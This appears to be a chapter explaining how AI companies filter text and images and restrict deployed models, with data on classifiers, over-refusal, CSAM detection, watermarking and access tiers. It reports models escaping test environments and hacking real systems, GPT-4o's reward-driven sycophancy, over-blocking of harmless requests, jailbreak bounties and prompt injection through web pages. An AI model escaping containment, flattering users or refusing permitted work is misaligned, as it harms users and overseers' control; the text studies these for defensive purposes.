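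Training such a filter is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the filter towards a score of 0.5 for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens that their probe scored as most likely to be harmful. The probe could then give the opening a low score and raise it only when the dangerous instructions began.

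Repeated checking also creates more chances for a false alarm, since one misleading score in a 1,000-token reply is enough to cut it off. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and using a similar running average once the probe was in use. A single strange word then has little effect, but several suspicious sentences still push the average over the threshold.

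### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results for filters that focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company tests these filters against people trying to get past them, because a single failure could be extremely harmful.

Sharma and colleagues described the first version in 2025. The staff begin with a written list of permitted and restricted content, which they call a constitution, though it is separate from the one used to train Claude. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes requests and replies for each category. The team translates and rephrases these examples and uses them to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies. When the rules change, the staff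 can edit the list and generate new examples.

The team first tested a prototype that put protection ahead of convenience. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across all ten test questions. About 183 of them took an active part, and the team estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's own website, which made it unusable as a product.

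To build a practical version, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content and used smaller classifiers. They also reset the thresholds for the two classifiers, trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. Under one limit, the false positive rate could rise by no more than half a percentage point on multi-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

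The team then tested this version on automatically generated attempts to get information about chemical weapons. Claude refused 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

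The 95% figure is only partly reassuring because it comes from automated tests of the practical version, while the thousands of hours of human effort went into the much stricter prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme found one method that defeated the first-generation system across many questions. Determined users can evade every kind of filter described here at least some of the time.

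Cunningham and colleagues set out to make the filters stronger while using less compute. They first replaced the classifier for requests with one that examines the request and the reply together, since some replies are plainly harmful only when read beside the request. This cut the rate of serious failures by more than half but increased compute use by 50%. They then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, and in the final design they replaced the smaller one with a probe on Claude's activations. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

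Cunningham and colleagues measured how much computation each design used as a share of what the older design used. They counted a serious failure when an attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
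| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe first, classifier second (final design) | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic estimates that the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so it can check all traffic rather than a sample.

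The change in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% in December 2025, when the new filters scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, they measured a refusal rate of only 0.073%. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe was also more likely than the classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests, so the remaining errors may affect mainly scientists and students.

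The evidence that the final design protects better than the older one is encouraging but thin. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final design over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious failure. At the older design's failure rate, they would have found between three and four on average. If the attempts were independent, that rate would produce one failure or none about 12% of the time.

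The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores for the same attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair caught more attacks than the two classifiers did together. A second check depends on its mistakes being independent of the first's, and this pair partly meets that condition.

### Errors on ordinary speech

Weapons filters have a fairly clear target, but filters for hate speech and harassment have to handle language whose meaning depends on who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how systems handle slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. They ran 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, through four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective API, an older Google service for scoring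 comments. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory.

The systems' agreement with the community's judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. The systems did worst on the slur reclaimed within Black communities, where nearly every score was below zero. WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

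The test put the filters at a disadvantage in some respects. The annotators judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the community, information that a filter given only the text does not have. WildGuard is designed for chatbot requests, not social media posts, and most of the models date from 2024. Even so, the same problem arises when a chatbot user pastes in a friend's message and asks for help replying.

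Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts of the systems that allowed it. Four systems improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. ShieldGemma had one of the largest gains, but its scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. Chance and Chang conclude that it had mostly become more lenient and no better at telling the two uses apart. Raising the threshold would have had a similar effect.

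More detailed rules can still help with ordinary posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and compared two ways of instructing a model. They either gave the model Bluesky's written policy with detailed rules for applying each label or showed it posts that Bluesky had already moderated. They scored the results by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

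On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the written rules and 0.59 with the examples. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged no posts but scored only 0.22 because it caught just 12% of violations. Models flagged roughly half as many posts when given detailed rules as when given only a list of labels. The examples made Gemma 4, an open-weight model, about 6.5 times slower and nearly tripled the cost of using Gemini, because the model had to reprocess all the examples for every decision.

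Specialised filters did worse than general models here too. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 on the random posts with its built-in rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. With its built-in rules, it also flagged about 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, though human labellers considered none of those posts unsafe. Meta designed Llama Guard to check conversations with AI models, so these results mainly show that a filter tuned to one set of rules may adapt badly to another.

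A model with an F1 of 0.60 on these posts would be much less useful where violations are rarer. About 2.7% of the random posts were violations, and Gemini's precision with the written rules was 55%. If it made errors at the same rates on traffic with one violation in 10,000 messages, its precision would be below 1%. The random sample contained fewer than 30 violations, so small differences between models mean little.

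The human labels were open to dispute. Two of the researchers reviewed posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, another open-weight model, had made different decisions, and they often disagreed about which decision was better. For such posts, a higher accuracy score may only mean that a filter's decisions match those of the people who labelled the test.

### When the rules change

When a filter works from a written policy, staff can change its rules by editing the text. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that this is less easy than it seems, though they report no measurements of their own. They point out that a prompt doesn't guarantee how a model will behave, and that a moderation rule may conflict with higher-priority instructions from the model's developer. Staff therefore need to test each new wording before they use it,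 which makes changes slower.

Neumann and colleagues also worry about the effect on human moderators, who learn what a rule means by arguing over hard cases. A community that leaves those cases to a model may lose that knowledge, and may even start writing its rules to suit the model. Neumann and colleagues want language models to assist human decisions and people to be able to appeal the results. A company could do both for account bans but not for every chatbot reply.

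*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to handle changing rules. Its system, CaseLaw, keeps the policy in a library of past decisions, much as a court relies on precedent. It was developed at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote. A trained model first summarises each new post in a fixed format and keeps the phrases that might matter to a decision. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, which software uses to measure how similar the post is to earlier cases.

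The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in the library. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and its current label counts as a vote only if the new post is close enough. The system applies the label with the most votes, or sends the post to a person if no case is close enough. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases and adjust their thresholds without changing the models. This method also avoids the expense that Majumdar and colleagues found with examples, because the software compares stored numbers instead of feeding old posts back into a language model.

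Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 RedNote posts about conflict between men and women, and moderators sorted them into four risk levels. The researchers used 40,000 posts for training, 5,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing. A revised policy with new exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. Under the new policy, the average precision of their system, CaseLaw, fell from 84.6% to 82.9% and its average recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A model trained on the same task in the usual way fell from 77.2% to 65.1% in precision and from 76.6% to 65.6% in recall.

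CaseLaw still requires human work when the rules change, because someone has to decide which old cases the new policy affects and relabel them correctly. Here the revision affected a fifth of the library. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how accurate, complete, balanced and up to date the library is. A mistaken precedent can lead to wrong decisions on every similar post, though staff can look up the case, see the reason recorded for it and correct it without any retraining.

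## Filters on image requests and finished images

A request for a picture leaves most of the picture unspecified. "A woman relaxing at a spa" is a harmless request, but it doesn't say what she is wearing, and the model may draw her naked. A filter that checks only the request can miss this. Pictures can also contain written instructions. Before releasing ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI tried to make it draw material, such as infographics, that would help a novice produce dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough that they might help, so OpenAI now checks both requests and finished images for biological risks.

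An uploaded photograph can change what a prompt means. "Put him in handcuffs" is an ordinary instruction for a cartoon burglar, but with a photograph of a neighbour it produces a fake picture of an arrest. ChatGPT has been able to make such edits since March 2025, when OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced a model that can transform uploaded images. Sexualised edits of real people's photographs later caused the scandal over xAI's Grok.

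### Screening the prompt and rewriting it

The first check examines the text of the user's request, with the same methods as any text filter. It can block an openly forbidden request before the company uses computing power to generate an image, but it cannot detect what the model will add. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test that measured the effect of this limitation. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, had an automated grader judge each image ten times, and used the consensus to decide whether the image was a violation. It then worked out which violating images each filter would have caught.

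| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In standard mode, the prompt filter missed 156 violating images, and the image filter caught 129 of them. The prompt filter caught 60 that the image filter missed. Both filters missed 27 images. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 20, so the second filter adds nearly as much protection as an independent filter would.

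A service can also rewrite a request before generating an image. In thinking mode, ChatGPT reasons about a short prompt and can search the web to develop it into a fuller plan. OpenAI trains the model to turn forbidden requests into safe ones during this step, so a request for a gory murder scene might become one for a street with police tape across it. This is partly a built-in safeguard, since it depends on training.

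Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as standard mode, but the filters caught a smaller share of them, probably because the obvious violations had already been prevented. These effects almost cancelled out, so violations that neither filter caught made up about 0.87% of all images in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The share of violations a filter catches therefore depends on what the earlier stages let through, and a low share may partly reflect a safer model.

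### Matching uploads against known images

Companies screen uploaded photographs for known illegal images by hash matching. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. A simple version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others. The distance between two of these 64-digit codes, h and k, is the number of positions where they differ:

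d(h, k) = Σ |hᵢ − kᵢ|

A resized copy's hash might differ from the original's in two or three positions, while an unrelated picture's hash might differ in about half of them. The software reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. A higher threshold finds more heavily altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a commercial service that works this way. The service hashes each upload, compares the hash with an index of known CSAM and returns a distance for every match.

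*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) explains that hash matching has suited child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because, historically, a fairly limited stock of several hundred thousand images circulated repeatedly. Companies share hashes of these images through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that acts as a clearinghouse. Anthropic used hash matching to find and report 859 uploaded images between April 2024 and March 2025.

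New photographs and newly generated pictures are not in any index, so a company needs a classifier to estimate whether they show abuse. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five such classifiers are commercially available. OpenAI has used one from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on uploads to its products.

In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier, which it developed with NCMEC's help and offers free to vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. That would nearly double precision and spare reviewers many false alarms. At fal, a company that tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed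 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught about 61% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real ones, it misses nearly two in five images of abused Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because other makers of such classifiers don't, and their classifiers may be no better.

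Operators that build on OpenAI's models may have weaker protection. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so the model could flag an abusive image as sexual without indicating that it showed a child. OpenAI's published accuracy figures for the model also cover only text.

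### Age, likeness and consent

A classifier can estimate from a photograph whether someone is under 18, but it may mistake a young-looking adult for a child or a 17-year-old for an adult. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes one way to handle this uncertainty in a video generator. When a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload, the system applied stricter thresholds to everything made from that upload, so it could block a doubtful edit without first establishing the person's age.

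Checks for likeness are easiest with famous people, because a company can compare a face with reference pictures. A private person, such as a colleague in a holiday photograph, is unlikely to be in those pictures. Even if software identified her correctly, it could not tell whether she had consented to the use of her likeness.

For Sora 2, OpenAI recorded consent separately from the picture, through an opt-in feature called cameo that let people control how others used their likeness. At launch, OpenAI aimed to block videos of any other real person and restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. These limits protect people who never hear about the request, but they also stop a family from animating a photograph of a dead grandparent, who cannot opt in.

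### Checking the finished picture

The check on the finished picture has the most direct evidence, because it can examine what the model actually drew. An early and widely distributed example came with the open-weight model Stable Diffusion. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* says that the checker was built on CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called vectors. CLIP's training places a picture close to captions that describe it. The checker converted each finished picture into a vector v and compared it with a stored vector c for each forbidden concept, using their cosine similarity:

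cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, a picture at (3, 4) and a concept at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The checker flagged a picture if its similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold.

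This method needs little computation, but it can detect only what resembles a concept on its list. Another detector that uses CLIP vectors, from the research group LAION, correctly labelled 85% of images in a test set of sexual content but none in a set of weapons, which it had not been trained to detect. Comparing vectors also does not explain the result, and changing the policy means finding new vectors and thresholds. Users who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers could remove the checker.

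Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested that detector in *SAFEVISION* while developing a filter that, like some text filters, follows a written policy. The filter, SafeVision, is a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. The company puts its forbidden categories and their definitions in the prompt, and the model returns the category that applies. It can add an explanation, but this takes longer.

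Xu and colleagues built the training set from a public collection of about 400 million web images. A classifier picked out those that might be harmful. Four vision-language models then judged whether each image fitted the definition of its category, and the team kept only images on which all four agreed. They wrote six different question-and-answer pairs for each image, because training on a single kind of question had made earlier models worse at understanding images and following policies.

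Part of the training gave extra weight to the words that state the verdict. If pₜ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token at position t, training minimises

loss = Σ Mₜ(−log pₜ) / Σ Mₜ

where Mₜ is larger for verdict tokens than for the tokens of an explanation. A moderate extra weight improved accuracy. Too much made it worse, because the model neglected the other information.

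The table compares the accuracy of the larger SafeVision model with that of GPT-4o . The first two test sets are the team's own.

| Test set | SafeVision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| VisionHarm-C | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| UnsafeBench | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| LLaVAGuard | 79.5% | 65.8% |

On UnsafeBench, SafeVision's accuracy was about 20 points lower than on its developers' own datasets and barely higher than GPT-4o's. This suggests that a company would need to test SafeVision on its own pictures and rules before relying on it. Accuracy combines missed violations with false alarms, so these figures don't show how many legitimate pictures SafeVision would block.

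The gain in speed is clearer. SafeVision took 0.313 seconds to check an image and explain its decision, while GPT-4o took about 5 seconds. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week, or about 6,600 a second. If each copy of a filter handled one image at a time, keeping up with that output would take about 2,100 copies of SafeVision or 33,000 of GPT-4o. In a separate test where SafeVision gave only labels, it took 0.065 seconds per image, which would reduce the number of copies to about 430.

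Xu and colleagues also tested eight categories that were missing from the training data, including gambling, bullying and cults. They gave the models a written policy and four examples described in words, which avoids collecting more harmful pictures. SafeVision did about as well as general vision-language models and much better than two specialised filters. A smaller version of SafeVision tended to use the categories it had learned in training, even when the prompt defined new ones.

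### Blocked violations and over-blocking

OpenAI's Sora 2 card is unusual in reporting both kinds of filter error: missing harmful material and blocking harmless material. The company collected thousands of hostile prompts and ran them through a version of the video model without its usual refusals. It then tested the filters on the resulting video frames, captions and audio transcripts. The last column below shows the share of harmless material that the filters wrongly blocked.

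| Category | Violations blocked | Harmless material blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The self-harm filter caught more violations than any other, but it also blocked more harmless material, which is what a low threshold would produce. For sexual content, however, the filters both caught more violations and blocked less harmless material when a real person's likeness was involved than when it wasn't.

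OpenAI reports that the larger ChatGPT Images 2.5 model produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of hostile sexual prompts, while the safeguards blocked 89.1%. For hostile political prompts, the figures were 90.4% and 9.2%. A failure of the filters would therefore expose far more sexual images than political ones. Version 2.5 let through a forbidden picture for 1.09% of hostile prompts, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

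OpenAI gives no over-blocking rate for either version. At 4 billion images a week, each percentage point of over-blocking would mean about 40 million legitimate images refused. Users' complaints show what kinds of work are affected, but not how often. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the output filter repeatedly rejected images requested through the API as sexual, although ChatGPT would draw the same scenes. In another forum post, *Nano Banana Pro*, a user of Google's image model complained that its filter blocked whole categories of clothing and forced small fashion businesses back to expensive photoshoots.

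### Public figures and children

Companies disagree about whether to block all depictions of public figures. At launch, Sora 2 did not generate videos of public figures from text, and other real people could appear only if they had opted in. According to NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, Midjourney blocked every request for images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Google's Nano Banana Pro had no stated policy against depicting public figures. NewsGuard requested such images in nine prompts, and the model produced them every time, including a realistic picture of a news report about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary.

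For ChatGPT Images, OpenAI focuses on what the picture shows and treats political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations. A complete block on images of real people is easier to apply, at least when the user names the person, but it also stops satire and harmless illustrations. A rule against deception allows those uses, but the filter must then determine whether a picture of a politician at a podium misrepresents a real event, and the image alone can't show whether the speech took place.

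OpenAI describes its safeguards for minors in more detail than Google DeepMind does. Sora 2 applied stricter limits to users who might be under 18 and to uploads that might show a minor. Its public feed was meant to contain only material suitable for teenagers, whatever the viewer's age. For ChatGPT Images, OpenAI also runs several evaluations of high-risk content involving minors. Google DeepMind says that it filters Nano Banana Pro's training data and that its safety testing includes child safety.

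### Provenance marks

Once a picture passes the filters, the service can attach a provenance mark, as some laws now require. One common form is a signed record in C2PA, an industry standard format. The software records facts such as which tool made the image, adds a cryptographic hash of the picture and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it. If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. An editing program that supports C2PA can add a signed entry describing the change.

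The record is stored alongside the pixels in the image file, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels without the record, and many websites strip such data from uploads. The signature protects against forgery but cannot stop someone from deleting the whole record.

SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, changes a picture's pixels in a pattern that is too faint for people to notice but that a trained detector can find. The pattern carries over into a screenshot and can survive moderate cropping, compression or changes of colour. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack can weaken it until the detector misses it. The detector can also report a mark in a picture that never had one.

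Google puts a SynthID watermark on every image that Nano Banana Pro makes. OpenAI uses both C2PA metadata and SynthID for Images 2.5, so that the watermark may remain if the metadata is lost, but it gives no figures for how often either survives. Videos downloaded from Sora 2 also carried a visible watermark that moved, which made it harder to crop out.

If the altered picture of the colleague began to circulate, a surviving mark could help prove that it was fake. A missing mark would prove little, because the picture could be a real photograph, a generated image that has lost its mark, or the output of a downloaded model that never added one. OpenAI also has internal tools for checking whether its products made an image, and account logs might then help identify who requested it. None of this would stop someone from making or sharing the picture, and it could humiliate her even if all its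 viewers knew it was fake.

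## Limits on what a deployed model may do and for whom

Besides filtering individual messages and pictures, a company can decide in advance what a running model can do and who can use it, also without retraining. Some of these controls only tell the model not to do something, while others prevent it from doing so. Suppose the operator of the small-shop writing assistant doesn't want it to send emails. The operator can write "never send an email" in the system prompt, and the model will usually comply because its developer trained it to follow such instructions. If the operator leaves the email tool disconnected instead, the model can't send an email, whatever it writes.

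| Control | Who sets it | What enforces it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer and operator | The model's training | No, it only instructs |
| Operator settings | Operator, within the developer's limits | The developer's servers | Yes |
| Tool permissions | Operator, sometimes the user | The program that runs the tools | Yes, if that program is secure |
| Rate limit | Developer or operator | The server, which counts requests | Yes, but only per account |
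| Age check | Developer or operator | An age estimate or identity document | Yes, if the result is right |
| Parental controls | Parent | Settings on the child's account | Yes for disabled features, less so for sensitive topics |
| Country block | Developer, sometimes on a government's order | Checks on the user's location | Yes, unless the user hides it |
| Verified access | Developer, sometimes with a government | Identity checks and account permissions | Yes for who gets in, less so for what they do |
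| Withdrawal | Developer, sometimes on a government's order | The server, which stops running the feature or version | Yes, for hosted models |

### Instructions and permissions

A model that uses a tool produces text in an agreed format, such as the name of an email function followed by an address and a message. A separate program reads this text and decides whether to run the function. That program holds the list of permitted tools, so a user can't add a tool by persuading the model to ignore its instructions, and neither can an attacker by hiding instructions in a web page that the model reads.

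However, permissions do not distinguish legitimate uses of an action from harmful ones. The assistant's permission to email customers, for example, covers both a newsletter and a fake bank warning. The operator can narrow it by allowing only addresses on the shop's customer list or by having a person approve each message.

Permissions also depend on the software that enforces them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments. Some of them hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Withholding a permission prevents a user from persuading a model to take the forbidden action, but it may not stop a model that can find flaws in the enforcing software.

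System prompts remain useful because they can express rules that a list of tools cannot, such as "discuss only shop business" or "don't guess at delivery dates". They also take effect with the next message, so a bad instruction can do harm just as quickly.

### Grok's altered prompts

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. For several hours, Grok spread false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

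xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. Its statement, which IT-Online quotes, describes a change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies and values. Neowin notes that xAI did not name the person responsible, and that whoever it was had got around the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts, the chatbot briefly censored some sources.

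The May change shows how crude a control a system prompt can be. Grok's system prompt preceded every conversation, so a badly worded instruction about South Africa could affect answers on any subject. Millions of people could see the results without anyone having to retrain Grok or test a new version first.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to invite comments on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team working around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems miss. The review requirement addresses the fault most directly. Publication helps only if the published text matches what the servers run, and an employee who can evade review might also skip publication.

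It can also be hard to tell whether a prompt caused a strange answer. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May change was the cause.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

When the fault is in the model itself, a company can roll it back to an earlier version. This requires no new training, but the company must have kept the earlier version and must control the servers. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 after an update made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

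OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

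The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals that guide training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on malicious users, whereas this harm came from how the model behaved towards ordinary ones. Users seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small group and compared the results. These tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so they were poorly suited to revealing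 it.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look fine. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, consider letting volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates.

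A company can also withdraw a single feature and leave the model running, as xAI did with parts of Grok's image editing.

### Limits by account, age and place

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given period. It controls costs, but it also matters for safety because many attacks depend on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

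1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Bengio and colleagues' figure of roughly 50% success in ten attempts implies that q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is about 6.7%. A limit of three attempts would cut the attacker's chance of success to about 19%, but an attacker with five accounts would get 15 attempts and a 65% chance. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so these figures probably overstate how well the limit works. A company has to know who its users are to apply the limit to each person and not just each account.

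Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which a user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can ban accounts that belong to people under 18 or were created from an unsupported location.

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but restricts what they see. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link a teenager's account to their own, set hours when the teenager can't use it, and switch off features such as image generation. In January 2026 it began estimating whether users are under 18 from how they use ChatGPT. Adults misjudged as under 18 can prove their age with a selfie. Estimating age spares most adults an identity check, but some teenagers will be mistaken for adults.

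Location is easier to estimate than age, because an internet address usually reveals the country, though software that reroutes the connection can disguise it. Nationality is much harder to estimate, because an internet address can't distinguish a French engineer in Texas from her American colleagues. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* links the order to the government's claim that people could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, possibly because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals.

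O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. By October, Anthropic again had a Fable model on general release.

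### Verified access for security research and biology

Finding a weakness in a program is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. The Hacker News (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that its Mythos-class model could sometimes turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within minutes, a job that used to take weeks. Anthropic therefore gives its generally available models filters that "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Verified access lifts some of those filters for people who can show a legitimate purpose.

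Cycode, a security company in the programme, says that Anthropic divides the blocked work into two categories. Writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk has little or no defensive use, so it stays blocked for everybody. Verified users can get access to work with a clear defensive use, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove that it exists.

Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, which Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) sets out:

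- **Defense** covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply.
- **Red Team** adds authorised attacks on a client's systems to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized** has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic vets each one together with the US government.

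An operator can narrow the access further. On Anthropic's developer platform, for example, a customer's administrator assigns access by workspace, so a company can give it to its security team but not its marketing department.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, and a Red tier, which includes GPT-5.6-Cyber. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports how often OpenAI's models complied with a set of security researchers' requests in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. Blue membership made almost no difference on these requests, perhaps because the test concentrated on the riskier work that OpenAI reserves for Red.

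Anthropic loosens restrictions mainly by relaxing the filters around its models, while OpenAI's Red tier offers a model trained to refuse less, so only the permission to use it is added after training. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026), OpenAI trained the newer GPT-6 Cyber to be more careful about users' intent and put stricter guardrails around it.

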